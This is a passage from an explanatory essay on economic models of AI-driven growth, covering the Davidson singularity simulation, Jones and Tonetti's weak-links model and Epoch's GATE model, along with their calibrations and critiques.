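Growth is fairly moderate for most of the time before the singularity. The growth rate has only doubled by the halfway point, and nearly all the improvement in software comes in the final tenth of the period. The starting growth rate strongly affects the date because the economy spends most of its time growing at close to that rate. Extreme growth lasts only briefly at the end, so capping growth at, say, 500% a year would prevent the singularity without much changing the years before it, while a limit that took effect when software was 30 times better would change nearly everything.

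Using 200% as the stand-in also shortens the timeline by only 2.5 years. Growth passes that mark after 7.5 years instead of 10 in the faster case, and after 47.5 years instead of 50 in the slower case. The difference is the same in both cases because the two paths are identical once they reach the same growth rate.

The multi-sector simulation has no single number equivalent to e or g. Software, hardware, general technology and the stock of chips each have their own starting speed, and each affects the others. But part of the rule still holds: if every process in the model ran at half the speed, the same events would happen in the same order and take twice as long.

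### A forecast made with the same kind of equation

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) cites the best-known date produced this way. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve of this family to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. In their curve e equals 1, so the wait is 1/g, and a date 66 years away corresponds to population growth of about 1.5% a year.

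The curve fitted the past well but failed because the relationship behind it changed. For most of history, more people meant more ideas and more food, which supported still more people. In the later twentieth century, richer families chose to have fewer children, and the growth rate of world population has fallen since the late 1960s. A fit to two thousand years of data could not show that this feedback loop was about to weaken.

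The AI simulation likewise holds its parameters constant from the shock to the singularity. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that the return to software research must eventually fall below 1, because progress will run into computational and physical limits, and that nobody knows how far away those limits are. In the table above, software has improved 100,000-fold when a tenth of the time from the shock to the singularity remains. If the limits lie well beyond that, they hardly affect the date. If software can improve only 1,000-fold, growth stops accelerating at 40% a year in the slower case and 200% in the faster one.

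Even with constant parameters, an equation of this kind yields one exact date and no margin of error. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* lists questions that the equation leaves open, including how uncertain the date is and how early an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth. The arithmetic suggests that acceleration would be hard to detect early on. A quarter of the way to the singularity, the growth rate is only a third higher than at the start. Software starting at 50% a year would by then be growing at 67%, and measurements of software progress are so rough that this difference is easily lost.

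### What the six years rest on

The starting growth rates are the most important inputs. The 110% rate for software matches the yearly tripling of training efficiency in the language-model study used for calibration only if it is continuously compounded. A quantity growing at that continuous rate triples in a year.

Software growth of 110% a year is hard to reconcile with a balanced growth path. With a return to research of 1, software can sustain that rate only if research effort also grows by 110% a year, and no human workforce can grow that fast for long. Hardware is less of a problem. With a return of 5, growth of 37% a year requires research effort to rise by a little over 7% a year, which an industry can sustain for decades. The software rate describes an industry in the middle of a boom, so it is a reasonable starting rate if automated software research arrives soon. If automated software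 research arrives in twenty years, after the boom has faded, the simulation should start from a slower rate and would give a later date.

The simulated economy also invests very heavily, at rates of 41% and 25% of output, which Davidson and colleagues call unrealistic. The economy in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation invests a fifth of its output.

In the model, each sector keeps a fixed share of the economy's resources, even when automated software research has become enormously productive. This makes the simulation easier to run and interpret, but real companies would shift chips and money to wherever returns were highest, which might bring the singularity forward.

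The simulation also assumes that when AI takes over all software research and the human researchers leave, there is enough computing power for the AI systems to be at least as productive as the staff they replace. If there were only a tenth of the computing power needed and λ were 1, software progress would immediately fall from 110% a year to 11%, and the feedback loop would start from that slower pace. The sectors with 5% automation would be little affected, because a tenfold shortage of AI labour would reduce their labour input by only 11%. An economy short of chips would presumably not automate all its software research at once, so in practice the shortage would make the shock later or smaller.

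*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows the same dependence in the simpler one-equation model, where software is the only technology that improves. The starting growth rate in that model is proportional to C^λ, where C is the computing power devoted to AI research. The strength of the feedback, e, equals λ − β and does not depend on C. Doubling the computing power therefore does not affect whether software explodes, but it shortens the wait by half if λ is 1 and by 29% if λ is 0.5.

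Finally, the simulation doesn't model training. In the simulation, each software improvement reaches every working AI system at once. In practice, developers often have to train a new system to get the benefit, and training uses chips that could otherwise run AI researchers. Training also takes time, and extra chips cannot shorten the steps that have to happen in order. A delay of a few months per generation would make little difference early in the simulation. Near the end, when output triples in a year and software improves far faster still, thousands of successive improvements happen in less time than that delay.

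AI systems also gain new abilities through training, but the simulation leaves this out, so their share of the tasks outside software research stays at 5% throughout. The economy could grow faster if that share were allowed to rise. Some of the simplifications therefore speed the simulation up and others slow it down, so the lack of bottlenecks doesn't by itself make six years the shortest possible wait.

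### Starting from slower growth

Davidson and colleagues test one of these inputs in Appendix C of the paper, where they repeat the simulation with slower initial growth and get different dates. The formula 1/(e·g) explains why the dates change and roughly by how much. If software, hardware and the rest of the economy began at half the assumed speed, with the automation shares and the returns to research unchanged, the main scenario would take roughly 12 years instead of 6, and the two 16-year scenarios would take about 32. At a quarter of the speed, the main scenario would take about 24 years. In all of these cases, the economy would still satisfy the explosion condition by exactly the same margin as before.

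The starting rate of software progress is uncertain enough to affect the timeline. In Tadepalli's simulations, the rate of efficiency progress is the largest single source of uncertainty about whether software explodes. In the one-equation model, a twofold error in g causes a twofold error in the wait. The full simulation would be less sensitive to an error in the software rate alone, because hardware would keep improving at its own pace and gradually speed up software progress.

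But a lower rate of software progress could prevent the singularity as well as delay it, because it would probably also lower the estimated return to software research. If software has been improving at 55% a year instead of 110%, and the estimate of research effort is right, the return is 0.5 instead of 1. The sum in the explosion condition for the main scenario then falls from 1.33 to 0.83, and growth does not explode. The break-even return of 0.67 corresponds to software progress of about 74% a year. Slower progress only delays the singularity if the rate stays above that level; otherwise, the main scenario has no singularity unless AI takes over more than 5% of the work in the other sectors.

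## The weak-links model: why slow tasks hold growth back, and the dates that follow

The six-year simulation uses an elasticity of substitution of one, so a vast supply of AI labour can make up for the slowness of the people who still do 95% of the work. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti set the elasticity at 0.3, let machines take over more tasks as technology improves, and fit their model to seventy years of US data. If automation continues as it has since 1950, they find that growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. Both results come from version 0.4 of the paper, dated 29 March 2026, and Jones and Tonetti warn on the title page that the numbers may change.

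### Production as a chain of tasks

"Weak links" are tasks that are all essential and cannot easily stand in for one another. In slides for the talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) uses the iPhone as an example. Apple has to design, manufacture, market and sell the phone and look after the customers, and failure at any one step can destroy much of the value of the others. In 1986 a single faulty seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although nearly everything else on board worked.

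In the model, either machines or people can do each task:

output of a task = (machines used × their productivity) + (people used × their productivity)

Within a task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, so a firm automates the task once machines can do it for less than people. Between tasks, the elasticity of substitution is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti base this value on estimates of how easily firms replace workers with machines and on the falling share of income that goes to computers.

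The model assumes a fixed list of tasks and treats each invention as a new way to do one of them. Farmers, for example, have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. This assumption keeps the mathematics simple, but it leaves out goods and services that require tasks nobody did before.

Automation here means any replacement of people by machines, including tractors and welding robots. By this definition, machines already did 81% of the tasks in US private business in 2023, and the economy was still growing at around 2% a year. Davidson and colleagues count only the tasks that AI performs and start from zero, so their 13% threshold for explosive growth does not measure the same thing as the 81%.

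### The gain from doing some tasks infinitely well

Suppose machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. The resulting gain depends on two numbers: the share of GDP that those tasks earn today, s, and the elasticity of substitution, written here as σ. With ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, which is negative when σ is below one, the CES function becomes a sum of two terms:

Y^ρ = (term for the tasks machines take over) + (term for all other tasks)

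In a competitive economy, each group's share of income equals its term's share of this sum. The first term is therefore a fraction s of the total, and the second is 1 − s. When output in the first group becomes infinite, its term falls to zero, because ρ is negative. The new Y^ρ is then 1 − s times the old one. Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ gives

new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

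Software earns about 2% of US GDP. At an elasticity of 0.3, the exponent is 0.43, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by 0.9%. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI taking over all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer. They assume that this work earns half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. Making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by 19% (the paper prints 18%).

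The table gives output after the change as a multiple of output before it. The last column is for tasks that earn 95% of GDP.

| Elasticity of substitution | Software (2% of GDP) | All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 95% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

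Infinite productivity is a less extreme assumption than it sounds. At an elasticity of 0.3, doubling the output of cognitive tasks would raise GDP by 14%. A tenfold increase would achieve nearly all of the 19% gain from infinite productivity, so making AI even better at the same tasks would add almost nothing.

The more doubtful assumption is that nothing else changes, which means the people who used to do cognitive work stop producing anything. If they all moved to the tasks that still needed people, and did them as well as the workers already there, those tasks would have twice as many workers and GDP would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. Retraining accountants as electricians would take years, so the gain would probably start near 19% and move towards 48%.

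Even 19% would be a large effect if it came quickly. Spread over ten years, it would add about 1.75 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the US rate. Growth would then return to its old pace, unless machines took over more tasks or the extra output funded more research.

### Bottlenecks in research

Benjamin Jones (2025) studies the same problem in research. Like Jones and Tonetti, he works with the share of costs that AI could take over, because nobody can directly observe the share of tasks. He suggests that bottlenecks could limit AI's effect on growth even when AI automates research and development.

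With an elasticity of 0.3, the formula implies that research effort would rise by only 35% if AI became infinitely good at the tasks that make up half of a field's research costs. Effort would rise to 2.7 times its old level if those tasks made up 90% of the costs, and to 7.2 times if they made up 99%. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones gives an example of the work that might remain for people. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

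If the economy-wide return to research is a third, multiplying research effort by 2.7 would eventually make technology about 40% better than it would otherwise have been, but would not raise its long-run growth rate.

In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, AI does 80% of software research and the singularity arrives after 16 years. With an elasticity of 0.3 instead of one, research effort in that scenario could never exceed about twice its original level, or ten times if all the displaced researchers moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well. Their main scenario has no such limit because AI does all of the software research.

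### How much past growth came from automation

The model is calibrated using evidence from growth accounting, which splits past growth into its sources. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that extra workers and machines do not explain. In the US private business sector, it averaged 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Jones and Tonetti also study agriculture from 1950 to 2021 and the computer, motor vehicle, retail trade and software industries from 1987 to 2017.

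No government agency records what fraction of tasks machines perform, so the two economists asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to list 100 to 150 tasks that had been essential to each industry since at least 1950. It then estimated how automated each task was at dates about ten years apart, and the economists averaged its answers. By this estimate, the automated share of private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The automation rate, the share of remaining tasks that machines took over each year, was therefore about 1.7%.

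Switching a task from people to machines brings no gain at the moment of the switch, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving faster than the person would have. This leads to a simple equation:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement)

The baseline consists of people's improvement at their own tasks plus all other sources of productivity growth.

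To find the baseline, Jones and Tonetti start from labour-augmenting productivity, which is output per worker adjusted for changes in labour's share of income. It grew by 2.3% a year. Part of that growth came from automation, which lets people spend more time on the tasks they still do. At an elasticity of 0.3, each 1% fall in the tasks left to people raises this productivity by 1/(1 − 0.3), or 1.43%. An automation rate of 1.7% therefore accounts for 2.4 points of growth. Subtracting that from 2.3 leaves a baseline of −0.1%.

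Since TFP grew by 1.2% a year in spite of that baseline, and capital earned 35% of income, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. A graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays today than one in 1950 was, so slow human progress at fixed tasks is believable. (Rising education does not appear here because the official statistics count it separately.)

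The 3.6 points are a minimum if newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average task people still do. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. If that holds, firms first automate the tasks where people are slow and labour costs are high.

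They then ask how much growth would have been lost if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used. They estimate that private business would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth. Better machines would have kept making the same third of tasks cheaper, until those tasks accounted for almost none of the economy's costs and further improvements hardly mattered. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of reaching 42%. In the four industries, if automation of new tasks had stopped in 1987, the loss would have ranged from 20% of growth in computers to 57% in motor vehicles. In agriculture, the loss would have been 28% if it had stopped in 1950.

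If the numbers are right, this strongly supports the general idea, because past growth required machines to spread to new tasks as well as to improve at old ones. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), the two economists gave a more cautious figure in a February seminar, attributing around half of past growth to automation.

The 87% depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true automation rate were half as high, automation would account for only 1.2 of the 2.3 points, and the baseline would rise from −0.1% to 1.1%, which is nearly all of TFP growth. The minimum lead of machines over people would then fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and for software it would become negative.

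Jones and Tonetti leave the share of lost growth blank for this case in their robustness table, but it can be calculated from their other numbers. A lead of 0.1 points multiplied by a capital share of 42% is 0.04 points, or about 3% of TFP growth. This too is a minimum, so automation may still have been important, but the method could no longer show it. The main historical result therefore needs a better measurement than a language model's estimate of how people worked in 1957. Jones and Tonetti acknowledged this in their January draft, calling the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

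### How automation feeds back into research

To project growth, the model adds a stock of ideas that makes machines much better and people slightly better at their tasks. As machines improve, they become cheaper than people for more tasks. Automation then raises output, and a fixed share of that output pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel. Because research uses the same mix of machines and people as everything else, automating the production of goods also automates research.

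The return to research is one third, Charles Jones's earlier figure for the whole economy. In the calibration based on past US growth, a 1% increase in ideas makes machines 4.13% more productive and people 0.5% more productive.

Some tasks are harder for machines than others, and the historical data do not show how hard the last few will be. The paper therefore considers three possibilities.

- **Machines eventually do every task.** No weak links remain, output depends only on machines and ideas, and growth explodes. Capital's share of income rises to 100%.
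- **People always do 3% of tasks.** Machines become so productive at everything else that output depends entirely on the remaining 3%. Growth rises for decades and then falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks. Capital's share falls to zero.
- **The share left to people shrinks towards zero.** Capital's share settles at around 36%. Growth may or may not explode, depending on how strong the feedback is.

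If people always keep 3% of tasks, nearly all income eventually goes to workers, because labour becomes the scarce input. Benjamin Jones (2026) likewise argues in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* that price changes and bottlenecks could make automation good for workers.

For the third case, Jones and Tonetti derive a measure of feedback strength, Φ. Like the sum in the explosion condition of Davidson and colleagues, it leads to explosive growth when it is above one. It is the product of two parts. One is the return to research, a third. The other is the effect of 1% more ideas on output per person, which combines the 0.5% improvement in people with 0.57 times the 4.13% improvement in machines. (The 0.57 is capital's 36% share of income divided by labour's 64%.)

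Φ = 1/3 × (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13) = 0.95

If Φ is below one, growth eventually settles at Φ/(1 − Φ) times the growth rate of population. With Φ at 0.95 and population growing by 1% a year, the economy would grow by 19% a year, which is enormous by historical standards but not an explosion. It would take a very long time to reach that rate.

### Two calibrations and their dates

The calibration just described treats AI as one more stage in the automation of the past seventy years. The second calibration applies the computer industry's record to the whole economy. In that industry, machines improved at least 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, and firms automated about 4% of the remaining tasks each year. With these numbers, 1% more ideas makes machines 9.96% more productive, and Φ rises to 2.06.

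| | Automation continues as in the past | Whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, per year | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Initial automation rate, per year | 1.7% | 4% |
| Feedback strength Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth at the start, per year | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2040, per year | 2.2% | 9.6% |
| Income in 2040, compared with steady 2% growth | 1.03 times | 2.4 times |
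| Income in 2060, compared with steady 2% growth | 1.13 times | infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

The paper's introduction says that growth reaches 2.5% by 2075 in the first calibration. Its charts suggest a slightly faster path, with growth of 2.5% in about 2060 and 2.9% in about 2080. Growth accelerates throughout, but so slowly that the average person in 2060 is only 13% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%.

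For about 75 years, the three long-run possibilities produce almost the same GDP path. In the first calibration, it would be impossible to tell from GDP until near the end of the century whether machines would eventually do every task or people would always keep 3% of them. The share of tasks that can never be automated therefore has almost no bearing on forecasts for 2050, although it is decisive for the distant future.

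In the computer calibration, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 if machines eventually do every task or if the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero. If people always keep 3% of tasks, growth eventually slows and income stays finite.

These dates need the same care as the six-year figure, because the simulation starts in 2020 and its computer calibration has the economy already growing by 4.2% a year, about twice as fast as the real one. The result is best read as a singularity roughly forty years after machines everywhere start to improve at the computer industry's pace. If that happened in 2030, the singularity would come around 2070.

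The simple formula for the wait, 1/(e·g), also applies here, with the feedback strength e equal to Φ − 1. For the computer calibration, it gives 1/(1.06 × 0.042), or 23 years. In the full simulation, the wait is nearly twice as long because the feedback reaches full strength only when people have almost no tasks left.

The historical calibration is also very close to the line between explosive and steady growth. According to a rough formula in the paper, Φ equals one when the initial automation rate is 1.75%, and ChatGPT's estimate is 1.7%. Half that rate would give a Φ of about 0.57 and long-run growth of only 1.3% a year, below today's. If the estimate of past automation is too high, the flywheel is weaker than Jones and Tonetti think. But crossing the line slightly would make little difference this century, because growth changes very slowly near the line on either side.

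### How the dates moved between drafts

Jones and Tonetti's January draft, version 0.3, used an elasticity of 0.5 and only the historical calibration. By May, Charles Jones was showing newer simulations in his slides. He calls the faster calibration "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

| Version | Elasticity | TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 | Income above trend if the past continues | Growth in 2040 in the faster calibration |
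|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 0.3, 15 January 2026 | 0.5 | 134% | 4% in 2040, 19% in 2060 | none simulated |
| Version 0.4, 29 March 2026 | 0.3 | 87% | 3% in 2040, 13% in 2060 | 9.6% |
| Slides, 1 May 2026 | not given | not given | 4% in 2040, 15% in 2060 | 13% |

Between versions 0.3 and 0.4, the projections for the next few decades hardly changed, but those for the distant future changed completely. In version 0.3, Φ was 1.40, so growth exploded even if the share of tasks left to people shrank towards zero without ever reaching it, and the simple formula put infinite income 178 years away. In version 0.4, the same case never explodes, mainly because the lower elasticity implies that machines improved more slowly in the past, which makes the flywheel weaker in the future.

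The 134% in the first row means that productivity would have fallen without further automation. That is possible in principle but hard to believe when existing machines kept improving, so the move to 0.3 also made the historical result more plausible.

In the faster calibration, the dates moved closer from one version to the next. Income around 2050 is 7.4 times its trend level in the March draft and 23.5 times in the May slides. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, a later draft apparently uses an elasticity of only 0.2 and still has growth of 13% in 2040. Since a lower elasticity slows growth in this model, some other part of the calibration must have changed in a way that speeds growth up.

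The January draft also includes a test that version 0.4 drops. If AI raised research productivity by 25%, once and for all, income in 2040 would be 22% above trend instead of 4%. With that draft's elasticity of 0.5, AI could produce that 25% gain by becoming infinitely good at tasks that make up a fifth of research costs. The slow path in the historical calibration therefore depends on AI boosting research no more than earlier machines did.

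### Whether past automation is a guide to AI

Critics of the model mostly accept its mathematics but dispute its calibration. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), published on 11 March in response to the January draft, Dominic Coey writes that a growth economist would have recognised all the model's building blocks ten years ago. He thinks the model is a reasonable way to measure past automation but doubts that it will change the minds of people who expect AI to transform the economy soon.

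Probably his best objection is that research should concentrate on the weak links, because the scarcer a task becomes, the more a company can earn by automating it. The model instead assumes that a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in fixed proportions. Jones and Tonetti note that research effort presumably shifts when tasks become automatable, but they do not build this into their projections. However, past research also followed profits, and its effects are already in the historical data. Directed research would therefore make the projections too slow only if AI can be aimed at hard tasks more successfully than earlier technology could.

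Coey also objects that the model does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI improving itself. It uses the economy-wide return to research for all ideas, although central estimates for software are much higher. A faster feedback loop in AI research could therefore arrive much earlier than the economy-wide flywheel suggests. Its effect on GDP would still depend on which new tasks the improved AI could do.

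Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers grow through investment. But machines in the model can already replace people completely within a task, and firms can already buy more of them. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they could do tasks that machines otherwise could not, which in the model amounts to a higher automation rate. Coey concedes that such extensions are much easier to propose than to build.

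Version 0.4 appeared eighteen days after his post and included the computer calibration, which partly answers the complaint about relying on past averages. Peter McCluskey, who writes Bayesian Investor, thinks even that calibration is too slow. He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because he thinks robots will do general-purpose work as well as a typical person by about 2030.

Jones and Tonetti list tasks that they expect people to keep for at least several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. McCluskey predicts that AI will surpass people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. He points out that the paper's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. He also cites measurements by METR, a research organisation,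 which show that the length of tasks AI systems can complete has been rising quickly. Those measurements cover work at a computer, and McCluskey himself extends the trend to physical work.

McCluskey believes the model would produce his forecast from his assumptions, and a rough calculation supports him. When capital's share of income is steady, output per person in the model grows by about 0.5% a year plus 1.43 times the automation rate. Growth of 30% would therefore require an automation rate of around 21% a year, five times that of the computer industry. If the share of tasks done by machines rose from 81% in 2023 to 99% by 2030, the automation rate would average 42% a year. Firms would also have to build machines fast enough to do all that work.

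The same calculation also casts doubt on his claim that the slow growth comes almost entirely from the low elasticity. At a given automation rate, raising the elasticity from 0.2 to 0.5 only raises the multiplier from 1.25 to 2, while the automation rates in dispute differ by a factor of ten or more.

McCluskey also argues in Bayesian Investor that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. It would stop mattering for human tasks, but an elasticity below one can also apply to energy or raw materials, and he expects energy to be among the limits on growth after 2030.

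Charles Jones uses history to support the case for slower automation. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all automated a great deal of work, yet US growth stayed at about 2% a year. Electricity and computers each took around fifty years to change the economy. Self-driving cars first completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in 2005, but more than twenty years later most driving still needs a person. Handling the last rare situations has taken far longer than the early successes suggested, even though driving is a single task with an enormous market.

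These examples involve technologies that engineers had to adapt to one task at a time. If a single AI system can learn most new tasks with little extra effort, they are weaker evidence of how quickly the remaining tasks will be automated. Jones and Tonetti do not rule this out. They call their two calibrations extremes and expect reality to be a mixture of the two, whereas McCluskey's forecast is well outside that range.

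Charles Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and he stresses that changes can be very large even if they take thirty years instead of five. He also writes that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing its dangers sooner. An economy needs nearly all of its links to work, so an attacker can do damage by breaking only one, for instance by using AI to hack the financial system.

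## Integrated models that include some bottlenecks and leave out others

Jones and Tonetti take the speed of automation from the past seventy years, whereas *GATE* (2025), by the AI research institute Epoch AI, derives it from the computing power that the world buys for AI. GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, comes with a web page where users can change the assumptions and rerun it. Tasks are complements in GATE, as in the weak-links model, so work that still needs people holds output back. The model also makes it expensive to add chips quickly and limits how good chips and software can get. In the default run, world output still grows by 23% in 2027.

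Epoch's own researchers think that figure is far too high. The run is still worth examining because it shows how a fairly standard growth model can produce such a number even when it includes several bottlenecks.

### How money becomes computing power

The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), reduces everything that goes into AI to one quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = Q · S

Q is the number of arithmetic operations that the world's AI chips can perform in a year, and S is how much useful work the software gets out of each operation. S starts at 1 in 2025. The stock of chips changes according to

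dQ/dt = I · H − 0.3 · Q

where I is the value of new chips at list price, H is the computing that a dollar buys (10^18 operations a year at the start), and 0.3 is the share of chips that fail or become obsolete each year. Better chip designs help only the chips that firms buy afterwards, while better software improves every chip already running.

H and S both improve through research, following Charles Jones's idea production function but with money instead of people as the input. The exponent λ is 0.14, so doubling a research budget speeds up progress by about 10%. Epoch starts from an estimate of about 0.4 for researchers, based on work on the Stockfish chess engine, and lowers it to 0.14 because extra money buys proportionally fewer extra researchers. The returns to research are about 1.25 for software and 5.2 for hardware when measured against researchers, but 0.44 and 1.8 when measured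 against money.

In GATE, AI systems never do research themselves. They speed it up only by making the economy richer, which pays for larger research budgets. GATE therefore lacks the technological feedback loop behind the six-year simulation. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, note that software in GATE could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000% a year.

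Progress also slows as it approaches physical limits. By default, chips can become at most 100,000 times better. For software, the paper gives a limit of 10,000 times in one place and 100,000 in another. The slowdown depends on the distance left to the limit on a logarithmic scale. If the limit is 10,000, software that has improved 100-fold is halfway there and progresses at half the pace it otherwise would.

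Firms also pay more if they expand quickly, because chip factories take around two years to build and rely on specialised suppliers. If the chips added in a year equal a fraction x of the existing stock, they cost

[(1 + 2x)^4 − 1] / (8x)

times their list price. Adding half the existing stock in a year costs 3.75 times the list price, and adding as many chips as already exist costs 10 times. Buildings and ordinary machines have a milder version of the same cost.

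### How computing power becomes automated tasks

GATE ranks the economy's tasks from easiest to hardest for AI. The effective compute used to train the most advanced system determines how far up the ranking AI can reach. At the start, computers do 10% of tasks. They begin to automate more once effective training compute reaches about 10^30.6 operations, and they can do every task at 10^36.5. Between those two levels, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 percentage points to the share of tasks they can do.

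Both endpoints are uncertain. The upper one comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the requirement by comparison with the human brain and evolution. Epoch lets users set it anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41. The starting share of 10% is the value at which computing earns about the same share of income in the model as in reality. The 10% covers only what computers do, so it is not comparable with Jones and Tonetti's 81%, which covers all machines.

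In GATE, the largest training run at the start of the simulation uses 5 × 10^25 operations, and automating anything new would take about 70,000 times more. But AI systems can make up for less training by working longer on each problem, as a chess engine does when it searches more moves. GATE allows up to 100,000 times more computing per task, which has the same effect as a training run about 300 times larger. The training run itself then needs to be only about 230 times larger. The simulated world starts with enough chips for 10^28 operations a year, so they could complete a run of that size in little more than a year if they did nothing else. New automation can therefore begin almost immediately, although the first new tasks would take a lot of computing to run.

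Once AI can do a task, the model calculates the number of "digital workers" by dividing the computing power assigned to the task by the amount needed to match one person. The easiest tasks need 10^15 operations a year per worker, about what early software for reading printed characters used. The hardest need 10^24, somewhat more than one estimate for the human brain.

### How tasks become output, and output pays for more chips

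Output has a familiar form:

Y = A · M^0.65 · K^0.35

K is ordinary capital, and M is the total labour input from people and digital workers, who are perfect substitutes within a task. The elasticity of substitution across tasks is 0.61, which Epoch took from the middle of the range of published estimates for whole economies (0.45 to 0.87). A is general technology, which GATE holds constant.

Even with unlimited digital workers on the automated tasks, M cannot rise above a ceiling that depends on the automation share f. If people who lose their tasks move to the remaining ones, the ceiling is (1 − f)^(−2.54) times what people would produce without automation. If they stop working instead, the exponent is −1.54. The table gives both ceilings and the cost of the chips for one digital worker on the hardest task automated so far, once training has caught up with that task. The chip cost uses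 the starting price of computing and excludes adjustment costs.

| Share of tasks automated | Chips for one digital worker | Ceiling on labour input if people move | Ceiling if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 1 cent | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 50 cents | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 50% | $32 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 70% | $2,000 | 21 | 6.4 |
| 90% | $126,000 | 350 | 35 |
| 100% | $1 million | none | none |

The second column explains much of GATE's speed. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000, but in GATE the chips for a worker on a task 30% of the way up the ranking cost 50 cents. Over the first half of the ranking, the only real obstacle is training a capable enough system. Once that system is trained, digital workers are practically free, and output rises almost to its ceiling.

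A rough calculation shows how this leads to growth above 20%. If the share of tasks done by AI rises from 10% to 30% in two years and people move freely between tasks, the ceiling on labour input rises 1.9-fold. Output then rises by 51%, or 23% a year, even with no additional buildings or machines. The match with the default run's figure for 2027 is partly coincidence. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, output would still grow by about 12% a year over the same two years of automation.

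The bigger difference from Jones and Tonetti is the pace of automation. In this example, the tasks left to people shrink by 12% a year, compared with 4% in Jones and Tonetti's fast calibration and 1.7% in their slow one.

GATE sets the world's investment by assuming an imaginary planner who controls the entire economy and knows its future. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital, and divides the chips between training new systems and running existing ones. The planner maximizes the total value of present and future consumption, with the value of future consumption discounted by 5% a year.

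This planner spends enormous sums on AI from the first year. Potlogea and Ho explain that workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and that AI would take over much of their work once it could do every task. Reaching that point even slightly sooner is therefore worth trillions of dollars of early investment.

### Which limits are on and which are off

GATE includes more limits than the four-sector simulation, but it leaves out several that could matter as much.

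| Limit | In the default run |
|---|---|
| Tasks that cannot easily replace one another | on, with an elasticity of 0.61 |
| Rising cost of adding chips or other capital quickly | on |
| Ceilings on chip and software efficiency | on |
| Heat given off by computing | on, but only at about twenty billion times the starting amount |
| Land and natural resources | off, though users can give them a share of output |
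| Tasks that AI can never do | off |
| Robots and other equipment for physical work | off |
| Shortage of training data | off |
| Laws that reserve some work for people | off |

GATE also has no separate limit on power supply, and it represents limits on chip production only through the rising cost of expansion. If users turn on the option to include land, it enters with an elasticity of one, as in Trammell and Korinek's model.

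GATE's most important assumption is that enough effective compute will eventually automate every task. The model has bottlenecks only until then. After full automation, chips and other capital can together produce more of everything, and labour input no longer has a ceiling. Growth then levels off at a high rate instead of accelerating for ever, because general technology does not improve in the model. GATE in its usual form therefore has no singularity, and Epoch uses "explosive growth" to mean more than 30% a year.

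Some of GATE's omissions make its simulated growth slower. GATE holds general technology constant, although technology has improved throughout modern history and AI might speed it up. The paper explains that if AI drove progress in general technology, output could become infinite in finite time, and the planner's calculation would break down.

Other omissions make the simulation too fast. The paper cites work by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 operations. With the default settings, full automation needs a run well inside that range, of at least 10^29 to 10^30 real operations, even after software has reached its limit. Effective compute cannot represent these delays, because it counts a billion chips working for a day the same as a million chips working for a thousand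 days.

### The default run against the record

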